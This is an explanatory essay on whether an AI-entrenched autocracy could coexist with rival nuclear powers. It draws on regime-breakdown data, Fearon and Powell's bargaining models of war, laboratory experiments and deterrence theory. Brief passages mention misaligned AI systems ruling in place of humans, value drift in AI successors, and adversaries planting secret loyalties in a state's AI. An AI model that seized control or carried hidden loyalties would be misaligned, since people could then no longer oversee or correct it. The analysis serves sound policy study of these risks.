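# Coexistence or war between a permanent AI autocracy and rival great powers

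## What is a world divided by a permanent AI autocracy, and why might it be unstable?

An entrenched AI autocracy is a state in which one ruler or a small group uses artificial intelligence to remove nearly every way their rule could end from within. No such state exists. The idea comes from research on the long-run effects of AI, and it raises a much older question in international relations about whether great powers can live for a long time beside a rival they fear or will sooner or later fight it. A great-power war (direct, large-scale fighting between two or more of the world's strongest states) could kill a large part of humanity if those states had nuclear weapons. Living beside the autocracy would also do harm, above all to the people inside it.

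This scenario assumes that one great power has become an entrenched AI autocracy, and that at least one other great power, usually a free society, remains outside its control. Each side has nuclear weapons and advanced AI, meaning either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them. Neither side begins with a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state defeat or disarm all the others with acceptable losses. Finally, the autocrat's AI systems do what the autocrat wants. The scenario depends heavily on this last assumption. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues that if people fail to give AI systems the goals they intend, the likely result is rule by the AI systems themselves,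 which is a different disaster from a human dictatorship.

Nobody knows how far off such a state is. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Repression with AI does not require AGI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compared AI systems under different kinds of government, found that features such as pooled personal data and gaps in oversight can further authoritarian control under any of these governments, even when the AI is not very accurate.

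The autocracy could also arise in an established democracy. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a head of state, a group of officers or the head of an AI company could seize power in one. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers aimed at large global problems, thinks that a totalitarian takeover of one great power, without world conquest, may be the most likely way for such rule to shape the long-term future.

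### How autocracies have ended

Dictators usually lose power to insiders from their own regimes. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* counts 303 autocratic leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of removal is clear. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, a little over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Revolts have since become more common and coups less so. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, extends the data to 2012 and counts exits of every kind. Coups made up less than 10 percent of exits in the last decade it covers, while the share of leaders who left amid revolt had risen from 4 to 12 percent since the Cold War.

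However, autocratic regimes often survive a change of leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy.

A dictator's death in office seldom brings down the regime. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, and *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports that the regime stayed intact through the following year in 87 percent of cases. Coups occurred in 6 percent of cases in the year of a leader's death, compared with 32 percent when autocrats left in other ways, according to an account of the same research in Good Authority, a political science publication. The risk still accumulates over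 several generations. If each succession carried an independent 13 percent chance of collapse, a regime would have only an even chance of surviving five of them. A successor can also change the regime's direction without causing it to collapse. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

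Economic failure mostly ends regimes by triggering other causes of breakdown. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) examined more than 1,900 regimes of all types from 1789 to 2016. Low income and slow or negative growth both predicted breakdown, and low income was linked to popular uprisings in particular. A crisis makes people angry, leaves the ruler with less money for supporters, and gives opponents a common signal to act. Breakdowns through defeat in war between states have come in waves, peaking around the Napoleonic wars and the end of the Second World War.

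### How AI could close the internal routes

All of these endings except foreign defeat depend on a ruler's need for other people or on the ruler's mortality. Finnveden and colleagues consider how AGI would affect each historical source of instability.

They distinguish rebellions that succeed because essential supporters, such as the army, launch them or stand aside from rebellions that could succeed even if those supporters opposed them. If loyal AI systems replace the soldiers, police and officials, no essential supporters remain who could turn on the ruler, and a crowd would have to defeat the regime's machines by force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that human loyalty can always waver, while a regime could far more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. Forethought's coup report argues that strikes would also be less effective once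 AI can do the strikers' work.

Surveillance would stop most revolts long before that point. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme version in which one human-level AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, eight advanced chips with combined computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, far more than any great power could afford for its whole population. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the annual cost to under $900 per person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need such thorough surveillance.

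The regime might avoid the problem of succession if medicine ended ageing, or if the ruler left the state to AI systems that hold the ruler's goals. Digital error correction, with copies in many places, can preserve a record of those goals almost perfectly. Keeping the AI systems faithful to the record is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and learning might shift their values. The regime could often reset them to an earlier, tested version, have other systems supervise them, and put important decisions to a vote among copies with different histories. Finnveden and colleagues think this would probably work, but say they cannot rule out every source of drift.

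Economic failure is not on their list. The same reasoning seems to apply to it, though nobody has tested this inference. A government funded by automated industry can keep paying for automated police while the population is poor and furious. It cannot do so if the industry itself fails, and a dictator whom nobody contradicts might well cause that failure through bad decisions.

### Why each side would have a reason to attack

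With the internal routes to the regime's fall closed, foreign intervention is the main one left. There is a faint precedent in Svolik's observation that dictators who have subdued their inner circle still fall in other ways, as Saddam Hussein did to a foreign occupier, Muammar Qaddafi to an uprising, and Stalin to a stroke. AI might protect a dictator from uprisings and strokes, but it would not by itself protect him from a foreign occupier.

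Rival powers can reasonably wait out an ordinary dictatorship, because it will probably change or collapse without anyone invading it. Waiting achieves much less against an entrenched regime, and if that regime is cruel, its cruelty has no expected end. If it is also growing fast, the rivals may fear for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a country that became much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could turn into a de facto world government. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar fear, with the United States as the feared state. They argue that governments that expect a rival's AI to threaten their country's survival could come to see a risk of nuclear escalation as worth taking to stop it. A war started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later is called a preventive war.

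The autocrat can reason in the same way. Only the rival powers could now end the regime. They might invade, or their intelligence services might corrupt the AI systems the regime depends on. Forethought's coup report lists foreign adversaries among those who could plant secret loyalties in a state's AI. Even the rivals' example might do harm, as Caplan thinks the sight of richer and happier societies did among Soviet party members. A ruler who has removed every internal threat would have an obvious reason to want the external one gone too, and each side can work out what the other is thinking.

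This argument is about motives and doesn't show that a foreign attack would become more likely. Foreign intervention accounted for 16 of Svolik's 303 cases. If AI closes the other routes, that share would rise toward 100 percent even if the chance of a foreign attack in any given year stayed the same. No foreign army has overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. Rivals would also have to consider what they would gain. Geddes and colleagues report preliminary evidence that dictatorships ended by force or violence are less likely to give way to democracy, and they warn that foreign military intervention may remove a repressive regime without producing a free one.

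### How permanent is permanent?

The strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-in*, about institutions that last for millions of years or longer, concern an institution that already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". The autocracy here is assumed to lack this dominance, which also affects its internal security. Finnveden and colleagues are optimistic about loyal AI partly because a dominant institution could forbid competing systems and test its own for as long as it liked. It could even halt technological progress. A regime with armed rivals can do none of this safely. It has to keep adopting newer AI to match them, probably before anyone fully understands it.

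That lends some support to the opposite view. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines lack the psychology that loyalty depends on, regimes cannot punish them, and they may develop in ways nobody predicted. It also argues that automation leaves more and more citizens redundant and disaffected. Those citizens are less of a threat if the regime no longer needs them. The doubt about the machines is more serious, and competition with free rivals would increase it.

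Permanence is also a matter of degree. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, military regimes failed at a rate of about 13 percent a year and monarchies at about 2 percent. If those rates held constant, half of the military regimes would be gone in 5 years and half of the monarchies in about 34. If AI cut the rate of internal collapse to 0.1 percent a year, it would take almost 700 years for half of the regimes to collapse, which is permanent for most political purposes, though not forever. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a ruler might first secure a few decades of stability and then extend them step by step. Rival governments would therefore face a regime that was becoming harder to overthrow, with no clear date on which it became impossible, and they would have to guess its rate of collapse because they could not observe it.

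Estimates of the chance that a totalitarian regime will lastingly dominate the whole world are low and rough. 80,000 Hours puts it below 1 percent over roughly the next century, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. In a divided world, however, resistance to a nuclear-armed state could also start a war.

### Deterrence and the courses open to such a world

What stands between these motives and a war is mainly deterrence: a state prevents an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it gained. With nuclear weapons the threatened loss is retaliation. Put crudely, an attack is unattractive as long as

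gain from attacking < chance of retaliation × harm from retaliation.

Nuclear retaliation would do so much harm that even a modest chance of it can outweigh a great prize. The decision to attack therefore depends on whether the victim has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States protect this capability by hiding weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 would be enough to ruin a country. This makes a decisive advantage hard to get. Patell and Guest note that a state that wanted one would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that it is not clear that AI could ever make that possible.

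If deterrence holds, the two sides may coexist, which here means only a lasting absence of great-power war between them. Coexistence could be hostile, with closed borders, large arsenals and regular crises, or cooperative, with trade and arms agreements, perhaps enforced by AI systems that both sides build.

Either side might start a war deliberately. The free powers might strike to stop the autocracy from becoming unbeatable or to liberate its people, and the autocrat might strike to remove the last threat to the regime. War could also start without being planned. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one might not know that an enemy had already compromised its computer systems. Automated weapons would leave less time to reconsider.

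In the remaining course, one side pulls so far ahead that the other gives in without a fight. 80,000 Hours observes that a state with a large enough lead might only need to threaten its rivals to make them adopt its policies or hand over critical systems. Either the autocracy or the free powers could win this way. One course can also lead to another, since forty years of hostile peace can end in an accident or a surrender.

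These outcomes differ greatly in severity. The worst are usually called existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. A nuclear war that killed billions would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recovered. A dictatorship can qualify without killing everyone if it covers the world and never ends, and Finnveden and colleagues count the permanent adoption of bad values as a possible case. An autocracy that controls one great power while others stay free does not meet the definition. But both the autocracy and an attempt to destroy it may be existential risk factors, which raise the chance of such a catastrophe. Writers on strategy often use "existential threat" more narrowly, for a danger to the survival of one state. A government can face that kind of threat, and go to war over it, even when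 humanity as a whole is not at risk of an existential catastrophe.

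## Why would the two sides fight when a settlement would cost both less?

A war between an entrenched AI autocracy and its rivals could end with a moved border, a fallen regime, a disarmed loser, or two exhausted sides roughly where they began. Whatever the outcome, both sides would be better off agreeing to it beforehand, because they would keep the people and cities that fighting would destroy. Fear and ambition do not explain why they would fail to agree, since a frightened government can ask for concessions and a government that wants to avoid an attack can make them.

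The political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) treats this question as the central puzzle about war. Fearon accepts that in practice some wars happen because leaders are irrational or do not suffer the consequences of the wars they order, but he asks why two rational governments that consider the costs of war might still fight. The lack of a world government to stop them does not explain why they could not find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and neither does each side's expectation that it will gain more than it loses.

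### The bargaining range

In Fearon's model two states, A and B, have to divide something worth 1. It could be territory, influence over smaller countries, or control of a resource. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The war costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB. So A can expect p − cA from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − cB. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − cA. B prefers peace if it has to leave A less than p + cB. Both do better than in a war whenever

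p − cA < A's share < p + cB.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so if war costs anything, there are settlements that both sides prefer to it. Suppose p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and both sides do better with any settlement that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. If A's share is 0.6, each side is 0.1 better off than if it had fought.

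The costs here are relative to what the winner would gain. A war that kills a million people might count as a cost of 0.1 to a ruler obsessed with the prize and as a cost of 5 to one who hardly wants it. If the free powers care intensely about liberating the autocracy's people, or the ruler cares intensely about removing the free world's example, that side's costs shrink relative to the stakes, and the range of settlements both sides prefer to war narrows but does not disappear.

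A large imbalance of power does not remove the range either. If A's chance of winning were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the range would move to between 0.8 and 1, and B would have to accept very little. War becomes a danger when the existing division lies outside the range. If A held only 0.4 in the original example, it would prefer war to the status quo, and B would do better to give up another 0.1, or slightly more, than to fight. Such a peace could be ugly, because if A is the autocracy, it may mean abandoning small countries to A's influence. In the model, such a deal is better than war only in the sense that both governments prefer it.

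### Strength that nobody can count

To reach a settlement, the two governments have to know roughly which terms both would prefer to war, but each knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose war would cost each side 0.1 of the value of what is in dispute. If A believes it would win with probability 0.75, it will insist on at least 0.65. If B puts its own chances at 0.55, it thinks A's chance is only 0.45 and will concede no more than 0.55. No settlement satisfies both when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. Here the estimates add up to 1.3, and 1 plus the costs is 1.2.

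War can break out even if the two sides agree on who would probably win. Suppose both put p, A's chance of winning, at 0.6, but A doesn't know B's cost of fighting. A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1 and a 60 percent chance that it is 0.3. A can demand 0.7, which B would accept in either case, or 0.9, which B would accept only if its cost is 0.3. If war is worth 0.5 to A, the larger demand brings an average return of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A therefore does better with the larger demand, even though it carries a 40 percent risk of war.

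A can't learn how willing B is to fight by asking, because a reluctant B gains by pretending to be tough. In Fearon's model, announcements that B loses nothing by making change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. His main historical example is July 1914, when Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering" from St Petersburg. The warnings were true, but Russia would have had reason to give them even if it had been bluffing.

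Governments can make their threats more believable by doing things that a bluffing government would be less willing to do. Fearon lists five common ways, which are building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing forces abroad, and making public promises that would be politically damaging to break. Public promises depend on people at home being able to punish the leader for breaking them. Nobody at home can punish a ruler with a perfectly secure hold on power, so that ruler has to rely on spending, reputation abroad or limited fighting. An entrenched AI autocrat is about as close to that case as a ruler could get. Some of the remaining signals are themselves dangerous, because mobilising troops convinces people partly by raising the chance of war.

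AI probably makes all this worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as one counts missiles, which makes p, the probability of winning, harder to estimate. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they cannot show how good the models running inside it are. A state may also be unable to reveal much of its AI strength without losing it. Fearon describes this problem in the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have spoiled it. A government that had secretly broken into its rival's military computers would face the same problem, since the rival would secure them as soon as it learned of the intrusion.

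AI could also make war less likely by helping spies and analysts, and perhaps by correcting errors of judgement that have nothing to do with secrets. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders who met unexpected resistance in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances in a war. He suspects that failure to reason well about a complicated world may be a more important source of false optimism than secrecy. Good AI advisers could reduce such optimism if rulers listened to them, but there is no evidence yet on whether this would outweigh the effect of the new secrets. Handing the negotiations to AI systems would not remove the problem of private information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* predicts that losses from private information will increasingly appear in machine learning too, and calls this a fundamental open problem.

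But more information does not always bring peace. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that explanations based on secrecy give a strange account of 1939. Britain kept making concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew surer. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." If the free powers learned that an autocrat's aims had no limit, they might also become more willing to fight.

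Secrecy should also matter less as a rivalry goes on. Powell cites Fearon's later work on civil wars, which found that after a few years both sides usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Two great powers that watched each other for decades should learn as much about each other, unless their capabilities changed faster than either could track.

### Is freedom a stake that cannot be divided?

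A bargaining range doesn't help the two sides avoid war if no available settlement falls inside it. Some prizes, such as a dictator's rule over a people, seem to allow only two outcomes. If A's share in the example could only be 0 or 1, A would prefer war to 0 and the other side would prefer war to 1.

Fearon takes this possibility seriously in theory but thinks it is rare. Most disputes have many parts, and governments can link one issue to another, pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts. When an issue can't be divided, the reason is usually political. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The princes could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but this would have broken so many conventions that nobody at home would have accepted it.

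Much of what people mean by a clash over freedom can also be divided. If the autocrat rules one great power and free governments rule the others, the two sides have already divided what they disagree about. They can still bargain over emigration, the treatment of prisoners, foreign broadcasts, and the status of the countries between them, and the free powers could pay the autocrat for improvements. Their voters might hate paying a dictator, and the ruler might refuse prison inspections, but both are political obstacles of the kind Fearon describes.

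The regime's existence remains hard to divide. The free powers might demand that it end, and a ruler can hardly give up power in part. Powell argues that even this would not explain a war. Fighting over an indivisible prize is like a lottery that also does damage to both sides. They could instead draw lots at the same odds without the damage, with A winning everything with probability 0.6. That would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against the 0.5 and 0.3 they could expect from war. But nobody believes that a dictator who lost the draw would leave office, or that a free country that lost would submit to him, because the loser would still have an army. So the obstacle is what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the motive to break it. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration between two companies, which saves them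 the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

People do sometimes keep such bargains without enforcement. In laboratory contests run by Sheremeta and colleagues, players often accepted the result of a nonbinding peaceful procedure, particularly if they had paid to take part. We can't safely expect the same from a ruler whose life is at stake.

### Promises that the stronger side will break

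Fearon describes three ways in which an inability to make binding promises can lead to war. One is an advantage in striking first. He compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the example with p at 0.6 and costs of 0.1, suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did. A now needs a share of at least 0.65 to hold its fire, and B will leave it no more than 0.55. Deals that both prefer to war still exist, but neither side can trust the other to keep them. Fearon doubts that this has ever caused a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages mostly do harm by narrowing the range of acceptable deals, which makes war from other causes more likely.

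A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Advanced chips and data centres would raise the same fear. But Powell reports that, according to Fearon's later work, bargaining over such things need not break down if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from concessions that change it all at once. Opening the autocracy's AI systems to inspectors might be such a concession, if a single visit could let a foreign intelligence service take control of the systems.

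The most important problem here is a shift in power that will happen whatever the two sides agree. The rising side would like to promise moderate behaviour in future in exchange for being left alone today, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to get better terms. The declining side may therefore attack while it still can. Fearon stresses that it may do so without expecting an invasion, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later. The free powers could fight for this reason even if they were sure that the autocrat would never attack them, and so could an autocrat who expected only to lose influence.

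A simplified form of Powell's analysis shows how large the shift in power has to be to cause a war. The two sides share a pie worth 1 every year. Each values next year's pie at δ times this year's, where δ is below 1 and measures patience. A war destroys a fraction d of every future pie, and the winner takes the rest. The declining side would win a war this year with probability p₁, and from next year on with a lower probability, p₂.

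If the declining side fights now, it can expect

p₁(1 − d) / (1 − δ),

because a pie every year from now on is worth 1/(1 − δ) pies today. If it waits, the rising side can offer it the whole of today's pie and no more. After that, the rising side will give it just enough each year to make fighting not worthwhile. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + δp₂(1 − d) / (1 − δ).

War follows if fighting is worth more than waiting. Rearranging gives the condition

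p₁ − p₂ > (1 − δ)[1/(1 − d) − p₂].

The left side of the inequality is the fall in the declining power's chance of victory, and the right side is the largest fall it will tolerate. If p₂ is 0.5, the two powers will end up equal. If δ is also 0.9 and war destroys a fifth of everything, the right side is 0.1 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 0.075. A power whose chance is about to drop from 0.6 to 0.5 will then attack, because a fall of 0.1 is more than it will tolerate. If war instead destroys 95 percent, the right side is 1.95. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so there is no war.

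If the ruler is more patient, with δ at 0.99 and the same 95 percent destruction, the right side is only 0.195. All future pies together are worth ten of today's to someone with a δ of 0.9, which makes one whole pie a large bribe, but at 0.99 they are worth a hundred, so one pie is a small part of what is at stake. In this version of the model, a very patient ruler who is losing power might start a war that destroys nearly everything.

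That alarming result depends on an assumption about who benefits from peace. After the shift, peace saves the 95 percent of each pie that a war would have destroyed. The calculation follows Fearon in letting the rising side keep all of that saving. Powell's own model of preventive war gives it to the declining side, and war then requires

p₁ − p₂ > d/(1 − d) + (1 − δ)(1 − p₂).

The table compares the two versions. If p₂ is 0.5, the fall cannot exceed 0.5, so this kind of war cannot occur when the threshold is above 0.5.

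| Patience (δ) | Share destroyed by war (d) | Threshold if the rising side keeps the savings from peace | Threshold if the declining side keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.95 | 19.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.195 | 19.005 |

In the right-hand column, patience makes almost no difference. Real bargaining would presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. If the declining side could count on just 3 percent of what peace saves each year, then with 95 percent destruction no fall to 0.5 would be large enough to cause a war, however patient that side was. The prospect of nuclear destruction therefore protects against war more reliably than the left-hand column suggests, provided that the weaker side can still bargain for something.

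That proviso might fail if the rising side were about to gain a decisive advantage. Peace would then save that side very little, and it would have no reason to share even that. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, and δ is 0.99. A war today would still be worth 2.5 pies to the declining side even if it destroyed 95 percent of everything. Peace would be worth about 1.05 pies, nearly all of it from the single year before the shift.

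The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the war is the less destructive one (δ = 0.9, d = 0.2) and the rising side keeps the savings. In the model, the declining side attacks if its chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.5 in one year. If the chance drops by 0.02 a year for ten years, it never attacks, because the rising side can make up for each year's loss with that year's concessions. This may be the clearest way AI could make commitment problems worse. Economic growth has usually changed the balance between great powers over decades. If AI began to speed up its own development, the same change might take a year or two, which would be too fast for gradual concessions to make up for the loss.

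Fearon mentions a possible remedy: the rising side could give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European states once did something similar when they took territory and allowed their neighbours compensating gains. A state ahead in AI might share chips or slow its own progress, but its rivals would have to be able to check that it had done so.

### What the equations leave out

The model leaves out the ruler's own death. A dictator who expected to die in a nuclear exchange would lose everything he personally cared about, even if his country won, so for him d would be close to 1 whatever happened to the economy. A dictator who trusted his bunker might put d much lower. A ruler with five years to live and no interest in what follows has a low δ, and today's concessions should satisfy him easily. If medicine could extend his life indefinitely, or if he cared about an AI system that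 would carry on his goals for centuries, δ would be close to 1. Elected leaders tend to have shorter horizons. Since the patience that matters in the model is the declining side's, a declining permanent autocracy might be more dangerous than a declining democracy. This is an inference from the equations, and nobody has observed such a ruler.

The model also represents each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows that a governing faction may prefer war to a good settlement if victory would make it more likely to stay in power. That motive should be weak in an entrenched autocracy, whose ruler is almost certain to stay in power anyway, but it could be stronger in the free states.

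Other omissions make the numbers hard to apply. In the model, one side wins permanently, but a nuclear war might have no winner, and a limited war might leave the rivalry intact. The model also leaves out accidental wars. Both sides know p₁, p₂ and d, whereas real governments would have to guess all three, and a mistaken belief that the rival was about to leap ahead could start a war just as a correct one could. Fearon doubts that fear of decline was enough by itself to cause the First World War. German leaders did fear Russia's growing army, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Their fear made them willing to gamble, and secrecy and bluffing led them to misjudge the odds.

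### Shifting power in the laboratory

Historical cases nearly always involve both secrecy and commitment problems, so it is hard to tell from them which does more harm. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) separated the two in laboratory bargaining games. Conflict was much more common when players could not make binding promises. When power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. A case study of Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War supported these results. The finding about private information applies only when power is shifting, so it does not imply that secrets are harmless when the balance is steady.

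Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the commitment problem with students in Nanjing. In each of 20 rounds, a rising player divided 10 tokens with a declining player, who could accept the offer or fight. If the declining player accepted, they repeated this in a second stage with another 10 tokens. A fight at either stage cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 percent in the first stage and 30 percent in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth an average of 11 tokens (0.8 × 20 − 5). The rising player could offer only 10 in that stage and was free to break any promise about the second, so a purely self-interested declining player should always have attacked at once.

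The declining players attacked in the first stage 56.6 percent of the time. They were right to distrust promises, because rising players who reached the second stage offered less than half a token on average. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Version of the game | Prediction for selfish players | Attacks in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
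| Smaller shift (70 to 30 percent) | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding offers for the second stage | Peace | 44.3% |
| Same partner in every round | War | 37.4% |
| Players can exchange messages | War | 28.9% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens instead of 5 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token instead of 5 | War | 71.8% |

Each change either had the effect the theory predicts or made peace more likely where the theory predicts no effect. The theory was much less accurate about the amount of fighting. Many players kept the peace when the theory predicted they would fight, and many fought when a good deal was available. Binding offers helped less than one might expect, partly because in 42 percent of cases rising players promised less than the 11 tokens that would have matched the value of fighting.

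The result for costly fighting bears most on nuclear states. When a fight cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered the full 10 in the first stage, only 7.8 percent of declining players attacked, and such wars almost disappeared in the later rounds. The worry about patience also has some support. Abbink and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dustin Tingley in which giving the future more weight led to more preventive wars. The experiments can't be used to estimate how often governments would fight, because, as Abbink and colleagues point out, losing a few yuan in a laboratory is nothing like losing hundreds of millions of lives. They are better evidence about which conditions make fighting more or less likely.

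### After the balance stops moving

If relative power has levelled off, p₁ equals p₂. The left side of the condition is zero and the right side is positive, so this cause of war is gone. Both sides can keep growing, as long as neither expects to gain much on the other. An entrenched autocracy in a stable balance with its rivals is therefore much less dangerous than one that is still overtaking them or falling behind. This is true however cruel the autocracy is, unless its cruelty changes how much the rivals would sacrifice to end it.

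The balance of power may take a long time to settle, because each new generation of AI could put one side ahead. Governments would also respond to shifts they only expected, so even a balance that had been steady for twenty years would stop protecting anyone once one side believed the other was a few months from a breakthrough. The danger is probably greatest when AI is improving fastest, which may also be when the autocracy first entrenches itself.

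Powell identifies the expense of deterring an enemy forever as a further reason to fight, even with a steady balance. If the two sides are very patient, and neither gains much by attacking first, at least one will prefer war when it would destroy a smaller fraction of the world's resources than the two together spend on arms. If they spend 10 percent every year, for example, a war that permanently destroyed 5 percent would look like a saving. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinite deterrence "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government", and that the United States might have to consider whether to start the war at the best moment.

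The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, which eventually collapsed. Eisenhower's successors could at least hope for that, but military spending against an entrenched AI autocracy has no expected end, so the argument for a war that would end the rivalry would be stronger. The argument still fails if a nuclear war would destroy 95 percent of everything, since no arms budget comes close to that. But a government that believed its AI could find and destroy the enemy's weapons before they were launched would expect far less destruction, and at 5 percent the same comparison would favour an attack.

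## Would nuclear deterrence still work between states with advanced AI?

A government would expect little damage from a war with another nuclear power only if it thought it could escape most of the retaliation. Since about the 1960s, the great powers have generally assumed that they could not. If advanced AI made escape possible, either side of a divided world might start a war that it expected to win with little damage to itself. Otherwise, an entrenched AI autocracy and its rivals would be roughly as safe from conquest by each other as the United States and the Soviet Union were, even if one side's economy grew to many times the size of the other's.

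### Why conquest stopped paying

Before nuclear weapons, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's army before it could devastate the population. The economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that when both sides can do this even after absorbing a first strike, neither can protect itself by winning battles, extra weapons add little, and the outcome of a dispute depends on which side is more willing to run risks. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, thought that this would make even reckless rulers cautious, because anyone can see what a few surviving warheads would do to a capital city, whereas earlier aggressors could persuade themselves that a war would be short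 and easy. Theorists call this change the nuclear revolution.

Fearon applies the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population less than half the size of South Korea's, 7 percent of the United States' and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945 such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to force it to stop developing them despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

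He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the result. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose a government values a prize at 1 and thinks a nuclear war would be 100 worse than giving the prize up. Running a risk r to get it is worthwhile if

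(1 − r) × 1 > r × 100,

so the government will bid up to about 1 percent. If the other side fears nuclear war just as much but values the prize at 5, it will bid up to nearly 5 percent, and it should win even with the weaker army.

A ruler who thinks losing power would be as bad as a nuclear war will accept any risk of nuclear war to keep it. No foreign government is likely to accept that much risk to free the ruler's subjects. The autocrat would have the same difficulty conquering a free great power, because its citizens would probably value their independence far more than he valued ruling them.

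### What a disarming attack would have to achieve

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two kinds of advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly", the most complete form of decisive advantage, would overturn the nuclear balance itself and could do what it liked with its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might provide such a monopoly by making the oceans transparent, finding every mobile launcher, or perfecting missile defence.

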